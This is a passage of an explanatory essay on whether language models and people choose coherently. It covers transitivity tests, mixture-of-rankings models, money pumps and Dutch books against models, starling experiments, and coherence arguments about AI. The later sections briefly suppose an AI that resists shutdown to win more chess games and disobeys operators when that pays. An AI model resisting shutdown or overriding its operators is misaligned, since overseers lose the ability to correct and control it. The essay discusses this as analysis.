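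However, Chawla and colleagues found cycles in majority choices, which unequal noise of this kind can't produce. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

These cycles are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's 94% accuracy. Suppose a model's majority choices among 50 items follow one ranking, except for one reversed pair with ten items ranked between them. That pair forms a cycle with each of the ten items, but the ranking still predicts 1,224 of the 1,225 majority choices. Most pairs are also easy to predict because the items are far apart. With enough answers, a statistical test can detect even a tiny departure from a single ranking. For Qwen 3.6 35B, the excess shortfall on city populations was statistically significant but typically averaged only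 0.02 percentage points.

### One model, several rankings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may come from several rankings, each of them transitive. This is the mixture model that Regenwetter and colleagues tested on people, with noise added. For each answer, the model behaves as if it picks ranking k with probability wₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability aₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule for that ranking:

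P(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ [aₖ/2 + (1 − aₖ) / (1 + e^−(sᵢₖ − sⱼₖ))]

The effective number e^(−Σ wₖ ln wₖ), where wₖ is the weight on ranking k, summarises how many rankings a model needs. It is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings have equal weight. The people in the Moral Machine experiment needed three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.57.

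| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |

Another model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, scored 4.89 on the Moral Machine, but scores that high aren't reliable. The method allows at most five rankings, and when Chawla and colleagues tested it on artificial data, it recovered the rankings well only when there were four or fewer.

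Some of the rankings are easy to interpret. The most common human ranking in the Moral Machine favors children and pregnant women, and the second favors doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first, while Gemma 3's two main rankings resemble neither. Extra rankings of city populations, which have a right answer, look more like confused memories than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

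Explaining the models' choices as a mixture of transitive rankings may reveal something about the models or only redescribe their choices. The explanation does rule out some patterns of choice, because any such mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time, would refute it. But weaker cycles can satisfy the inequality, as they do for people, so the fit alone is poor evidence that the rankings are real.

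Prediction is better evidence. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the answers to the rest. In most cases it did at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved most on half-lives and the Moral Machine. The extra rankings therefore probably don't just fit noise. But the mixture had already ranked the items in the held-out pairs, and another flexible model might have predicted the answers equally well.

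Extra rankings also don't account for all the violations. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4's shortfall typically exceeded the expected one by 3.3 percentage points and GPT-OSS's by 2.6, yet the method gave Gemma 4 one ranking and GPT-OSS nearly four. A single ranking with this type of noise satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must cause Gemma 4's violations.

### A test on moral values

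Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the mixture idea more directly. They asked five models which of two briefly described acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical wellbeing. The descriptions came in six sets, from more to less severe, and each model saw every set in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices.

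A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picking one. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| Majority choices follow one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| At least 90% of the probability follows one ranking, for every pair | 8 of 60 |
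| Some mixture of transitive rankings gives these probabilities | 13 of 60 |

So a mixture of rankings failed for most sets. These counts don't show how large the failures were, and some may have been small. For example, a model that chooses x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 97% of the time breaks the triangle inequality by 0.01.

Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it as the second least bad.

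When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models passed the mixture test and had a single majority ranking. Gemini passed on average even though none of its separate sets did. Averaging can have this effect because failures in opposite directions cancel out:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Sum for the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
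| Set 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.5, too high |
| Set 2 | 20% | 50% | 90% | −0.2, too low |
| Average | 60% | 75% | 70% | 0.65, allowed |

(The sum is the first percentage plus the second minus the third. It can't be below 0, because any ranking with x above z must have x above y or y above z.)

Chawla and colleagues tested the single ranking separately for each wording and order, but fitted the mixture to answers from all of them together, so some of their rankings may belong to particular wordings. That would be a problem for the several-rankings account. If a model has one ranking when it plays a comedian and another when it doesn't, its extra ranking is a framing effect. They could check this by fitting the mixture to one wording and order at a time and seeing whether the same rankings appear each time. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gives some reason to doubt that they would, because it found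 that changing a model's deployment context changed how it ranked countries.

Evidence from inside the models would help too, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. They say only that models behave as if they had several rankings. It is hard to see how this could be literally true of a model that answers immediately. The same prompt always produces the same probabilities, say 60% for A and 40% for B, and chance enters only when the software picks a token, so there is no earlier point at which the model could have picked a ranking. The account could be literally true of a model that reasons first, because one chain of reasoning might focus on age and another on obeying the law. If it is, researchers should be able to sort the written reasoning by theme and find a different ranking in each group.

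### Does predicting words lead to cycles?

The philosopher Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models' preferences are guaranteed to be intransitive because of how the models work. He assumes that an ideal model's probabilities respect the meaning of sentences, so that its answers to different questions reflect a single probability distribution over possible rankings. Suppose the model gives 40% to the ranking A, B, C, and 20% each to B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. It then gives 60% each to A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it always outputs the more likely answer, its choices form a cycle.

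Goldstein overstates the problem when he says that a model's choices will form a cycle whenever it spreads its probability over enough rankings. If a model gives 50% to the ranking A, B, C and 10% to each of the other five possible rankings, it chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with 70% probability each. These choices don't form a cycle, even though every ranking has some probability. Whether a cycle appears depends on how the rankings conflict, and Goldstein himself says elsewhere that the extent of the problem depends on how far they agree.

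Real models usually sample their answers from a probability distribution, and he argues that two rankings are then enough to produce a cycle. But if each question is asked only once, a cycle may be only noise, as it may be for people. A model that follows one ranking with 99% probability on each of three pairs will still give answers that form a cycle about once in a hundred attempts.

The experiments don't support a guarantee either. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations, whereas Goldstein's argument would lead us to expect more violations from the versions closest to pure next-word predictors. A model's choices can also be nearly certain. In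 Wasson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 had 12 sets, and in six of them it gave at least 90% to one option in every pair, in line with a single ranking.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found few cycles in financial choices. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Four models always chose a over c after choosing a over b and b over c, seven others did so at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time. Comparing returns and risks is presumably easier than comparing moral violations.

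But Buchanan and Foster averaged each choice over both orders of the options before looking for cycles, so they may have missed cycles that depend on order. Order had a strong effect when the options were equally good. Given two identical investments, most of the models nearly always picked the same label. Adding a third investment that was worse than the other two also changed the odds between them, but seldom changed which one a model favoured.

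So Goldstein has described a way cycles can arise, but it doesn't have to occur. Cycles do occur, though. In 24 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets, a model that always gave its likelier answer would have chosen in a cycle.

### Taking money from a language model

Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) exploited such inconsistencies by constructing money pumps against language models. They also constructed Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose the model money whatever happens. For example, if a model says there is a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, and will buy $1 bets at those prices, a bookmaker can sell it both bets for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1.

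Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that even a perfect next-word predictor can be incoherent in this way. Suppose people who write in one format affirm a claim 60% of the time, and people who write in another affirm it 40% of the time. A perfect predictor reproduces both figures. A bettor can sell it a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents in the first format, buy the same bet back for 40 cents in the second, and keep 20 cents either way. These results concern beliefs, so they don't show that preference cycles are equally costly.

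A trader may be able to take money repeatedly from a model that has a single noisy ranking and no preference cycle. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, each offer starts a new conversation, and a penny charge for swapping doesn't affect its answers. If the trader keeps offering whichever option the model doesn't have, the model will give up A for B after two or three offers on average, and take A back after one or two more, paying a penny for each swap.

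Both pumps are easier to run when the model has no access to its earlier trades. Goldstein accepts that his argument doesn't rule out coherence within a single conversation, where the model can take its previous answers into account. An AI agent that keeps a record of its trades might therefore detect that it is about to buy back something it has just sold. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use cycles to extract wealth from whoever relies on the model, but they tested only separate choices. An experimenter could measure the danger by letting an agent make a long series of real trades, with and without a record of them, and counting its losses.

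## Applying one standard of outcome to people and to AI agents

Whether a person or an AI agent counts as incoherent depends on which outcomes we treat as the same, so a fair comparison must use the same rule for both. The human cases are a good place to look for that rule, because the evidence for redescribing the outcomes is much better in some of them than in others.

### Five tests of a redescription

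An observer who wants to add regret, manners or anything else to the description of an outcome can ask five questions:

1. Does the pattern of choices remain after we allow for noise? If not, there is nothing to redescribe.
2. Does the chooser agree that the outcomes differ in the way the observer supposes?
3. Can an experimenter measure the added feature, or vary it while keeping everything else the same?
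4. Does the richer description predict choices the observer hasn't seen yet?
5. Does the chooser keep paying for the feature when she can see what it costs?

| | Remains after noise | Chooser agrees | Feature can be varied | Predicts new choices | Keeps paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite guest | Invented case | Yes | Yes, by serving her alone | Yes | Yes, in cake |
| Maurice | Invented case | Yes, if he minds cowardice | Yes, by cancelling the mountain trip | Yes | Yes, to avoid hearing the offer |
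| Tversky's gambles | Yes, for a minority | No sign of it | No clear feature to vary | No, though a weighing rule does | Unknown |
| Gambles and regret | Mostly no | Unclear | Yes, by hiding which prizes go together | Poorly | Unknown |
| Allais and disappointment | Mixed evidence | Many stand by their choices | Yes, by changing what they expect to win | Unknown | Unknown |
| Disease problem | Yes | Mostly no | Yes, by rewording | No | No, in a similar problem about money |
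| Preference reversals | Usually | No, in one interview | Yes, by changing the units of the answer | No, a pricing error does better | Mostly no |

The guest and Maurice are the clearest examples of coherence over richer outcomes, but only because the people who invented them decided what they care about. Among the real cases, Tversky's gambles, the disease problem and preference reversals look most like incoherence. At least some people do choose in these ways, and there is little sign that they cared about anything that would remove the conflict between their choices.

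Regret is a believable concern, and experimenters can vary it, but the preference cycles it should produce are rare. The Allais paradox is the least settled case. An experimenter could ask people how bad it would be to win nothing after expecting various amounts, then use each person's answers to predict their choices.

Varying the feature is usually the most informative of these tests, because it doesn't rely on the chooser's explanation or on her understanding of the trades.

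### Hungry starlings

Suppose someone prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after dinner, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences don't form a cycle, because she has eaten in the meantime. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to introduce a problem with experiments on animals. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but a bird has to learn about them by eating, which changes how hungry it is.

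Researchers gave starlings a choice between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short one. Both provided 0.5 units of food per second of waiting. The birds had also experienced one of two decoys, each of which provided half as much food per second. Other researchers had found that adding an inferior option could change an animal's preference between two better ones, and had interpreted this as a sign of irrationality.

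But the two decoys also affected how much the birds ate. Suppose one decoy gives five units after 20 seconds and the other gives one unit after four seconds. Both give 0.25 units per second of waiting. If the bird then has to wait a minute before it can choose again, the first decoy provides about four times as much food per hour.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues therefore used extra feeding to separate the effect of the decoys from the effect of food:

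| Decoys | Difference in food eaten | Preference between the two meals |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Created by extra feeding | Changed |
| Present | Left alone | Changed, though just short of statistical significance |
| Present | Removed by extra feeding | No detectable change |

In the first two rows, the birds preferred the large meal more strongly when they had eaten less. With decoys present and no extra feeding, the gap in preference also grew during each session, as expected if a growing difference in food eaten caused it. The seemingly irrational response to a decoy was therefore probably a reasonable response to hunger, and an observer can fairly include a bird's energy reserves when describing its choice.

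Each group with decoys had only six birds, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger might explain an earlier result with grey jays, in which one group had collected about 62 raisins before the test and the other about 25, but they don't claim that it explains every inconsistency in animals. Their explanation of the grey jay result is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment in which both groups have the same number of raisins.

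When Herweg and colleagues tried to remove regret in a similar way, by hiding which prizes went together, people violated transitivity no less often.

### Why choices alone are not enough

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour wouldn't show which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The pair fits a pattern of behaviour π if p(R) = π.

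For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof is simple: let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce π. So an observer can explain the choices of someone who cycles among Tversky's gambles in many ways:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Money | With a method of weighing prizes and odds that produces cycles |
| To make exactly these choices | Perfectly |
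| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| To avoid exactly these choices | She always does the worst thing by her own standards |
| To lose money | With the planner from the first row, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants |

The second row is the trivial utility function again. The last row works because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

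When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for someone's behaviour needs only a few more lines to define the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so this strange explanation is almost as short as any can be. They argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

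That last step is a conjecture, and a sensible explanation might be the shortest. But reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to a program's length, so we still couldn't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants to win money or lose it.

In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet. She might want his money and call because her cards will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has an even better hand. We can't tell which from the call alone. We could learn more by watching her when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still have to assume something about how she chooses.

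The five tests rely on assumptions too. If we ask the chooser whether she agrees with a description, we assume she is sincere and knows what she wants. If we say that someone who stops paying has corrected a mistake, we assume she would rather keep her money. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and suggest that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

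### Assumptions that researchers add

Economists commonly assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under this assumption, a choice that looks random reflects something the chooser knew and the economist didn't. This can be a useful approximation. Rawat and Rust describe work that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But economists who assume that people choose rationally can't use the same data to test whether they do.

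A weaker assumption is that the agent learns, so that its average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that such an agent's choices generally reveal only its favourite action in each situation. An agent that has learned to take the best option needn't reveal how it ranks the others.

Observers can recover more by assuming that people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry one with an added factor, β:

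P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(x) − r(y))))

where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β for situations in which biases are likely. (RLHF is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers.) This allows an observer to give less weight to unreliable choices. But unless β is negative, it can't make someone favour the option she likes less, because even when β is 0 she chooses each option half the time. It therefore can't explain a person who reliably reverses her choice when the wording changes.

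If researchers know the form of a bias, they can correct for it. If we knew how much people overprice long shots, we could work out from a $5 price what the bet is worth to them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites work in which people's irrationality made it easier to infer what they want, as long as it was modelled correctly.

Intervening can also help, though not always. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who sees which slot machines someone plays but not what the machines pay. Suppose a machine pays out 20% of the time, and the player mistakes a quarter of her losses for wins. She thinks she wins 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 40% of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased player whose machine pays out 40% of the time, so the observer can't tell the two apart.

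Now suppose she instead dismisses losses on a machine because she already believes it is good. If the observer makes the machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased player will give up on it, but she will probably continue. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of losses can distinguish the two players almost perfectly, if the biased player starts out confident enough. But the method fails for a player who overlooks some of her wins and sees every loss correctly, because she sees a run of losses just as an unbiased player does. So an experimenter who varies a feature and sees no difference may have varied the wrong feature.

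### A dilemma about grain

The two arguments about competent agents depend on the grain in opposite ways:

| | Coarse outcomes, such as money or lives | Unrestricted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| People | Sometimes incoherent | Always coherent |
| Argument from human incoherence | Has real examples | Has no examples |
| Claim that advanced AI will be coherent | Rules out some behaviour | Rules out nothing |

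A critic could raise two objections to the coherence argument that describe outcomes at different levels of detail. The first is that people choose in cycles, so competent agents can be incoherent. The second is that even a twitching robot maximises expected utility, so coherence predicts nothing. Each is defensible at its own level of detail, but at the level that makes the robot coherent, the people are coherent too. The critic can offer the objections as alternatives, arguing that the argument's prediction is doubtful for coarse outcomes and empty for unrestricted ones. But she is equivocating if she uses both together as if they were about the same kind of coherence.

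A defender of coherence arguments can make the same mistake in reverse. They might excuse people's choices in the Allais paradox because people value certainty, conclude that competent agents are always coherent, and then predict that a coherent AI will resist shutdown to win more chess games. But if certainty can be part of an outcome for a person, obeying a shutdown request can be part of an outcome for an AI.

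Yudkowsky avoids this mistake in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, because he treats the usual choices in the Allais paradox as an error and measures human decisions in money and lives. But he predicts only that a powerful AI would look coherent to humans. The comparable claim about people is that they look coherent to less capable observers. Psychologists' experiments don't contradict that claim, because psychologists are as capable as the people they study.

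Using one standard means asking for the same kind of evidence about what people and AI agents care about, even though they may care about different outcomes. A guest may care about manners when a chess robot doesn't. If a developer says that the robot cares about obeying its operators, we can check whether it still obeys when disobedience would win it more games, and in situations that it never met in training.

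### Counting only what selection or training rewards

One compromise is to compare outcomes only by what selection or training rewards, such as food for a starling, money for a trader or task score for an AI agent. Two outcomes are the same if they leave the agent with the same amount of that reward. The twitching robot then no longer counts as coherent just for preferring its particular series of twitches, because nobody rewards that series.

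Most of the human cases still count as incoherence on this standard, but they differ in how much they cost:

| | Currency | Incoherent? | Cost to the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite guest | Cake | Yes | Some cake, unless good manners pay off later |
| Maurice | Money | Only if he pays for swaps | 3p for each round of swaps |
| Tversky's gambles | Money | Yes, for a minority | About 10 cents on average when they take the bigger prize from a neighbouring pair |
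| Gambles and regret | Money | Yes, for the few who cycle | Little, unless someone charges for swaps |
| Allais paradox | Money | Yes | No guaranteed loss, unless someone charges for swaps |
| Disease problem | Lives saved | Yes | None on average |
| Two decisions about money | Money | Yes | $10, however the gambles turn out |
| Preference reversals | Money | Yes | $1.50 per round, with prices of $5 and $3.50 |

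In the disease problem, the number of lives saved is a standard of outcome only for someone whose success depends on it, such as a health official. Both programmes save the same number of people on average, so someone who judged the official by that average would have no reason to correct the framing effect. In general, selection and training act on losses, and someone can violate the axioms without losing much.

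The result also depends on the period we count over. The polite guest may end up with more cake if her host invites her back because of her manners. The standard must also allow for what an agent already has, since the starlings' preferences changed with how much they had eaten.

Another difficulty is that an agent may be suited to conditions other than the ones it is in. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, starlings preferred an option that gave food less often but told them early whether food was coming. They had learned the odds, because when they could choose directly between a signal for certain food and a signal for a 50% chance, they chose certain food more than 80% of the time. The proposed explanation is that early information is useful in the wild, where a bird can abandon a hunt that will fail. In the laboratory the birds couldn't use the information, so their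 preference only got them less food.

An AI agent may likewise carry habits from training into situations where they no longer bring any reward. It may also come to care about things that never affected its score. So we can't infer everything an agent wants from the fact that it avoids waste, and if Thornley is right in *There are no coherence theorems*, avoiding waste doesn't guarantee full coherence either.

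### What human incoherence implies about AI

Grace accepts that the forces for coherence have limits, since they evidently haven't made humans coherent "in mere hundreds of thousands of years". She gives the Allais paradox as an example of the incoherence that remains. But she adds that well-designed computers have already done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She also says that how strongly an agent is pushed towards coherence depends on how hard it is to change, which depends on how the agent works. And she suggests that other forces may have favoured apparent incoherence in people, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

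Bales mentions a finding that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This seems to strengthen the case against coherence pressure, because greater intelligence may bring less coherence. A more intelligent agent can notice and care about more differences between outcomes, so its preferences can conflict in more ways.

However, this comparison also depends on how finely outcomes are described. Suppose a pigeon cares only about food and a person cares about food and manners. If an observer describes outcomes only by food, the person will look less coherent than the pigeon, even if neither has conflicting preferences. To show that intelligence makes agents less coherent, researchers would have to describe outcomes in terms of what each animal cares about and apply the same standard of evidence to both.

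Human incoherence shows that competent agents can keep inconsistencies that do them little harm. Bales gives the example of a democracy in which one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and the one after that prefers Z to X. Democracies can survive this, either because such reversals don't do much harm or because elections have other benefits.

It is weaker evidence about costly inconsistencies. Someone who loses 10 cents once a month on a choice like Tversky's loses $1.20 a year and may never notice. When Chu and Chu made the losses obvious, their participants soon changed their answers.

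The same small mistake could matter more in an AI agent. If a widely used agent makes it a hundred million times a year, its owners lose $10 million. They can search its records for the mistake and retrain the model, which improves every copy at once. People have no comparable way to correct a habit across a whole population.

Developers can correct only the inconsistencies they detect, and they have little reason to correct those that don't affect anything they value. If they grade a model on only one wording of each question, it can answer differently when the question is reworded without lowering its score.
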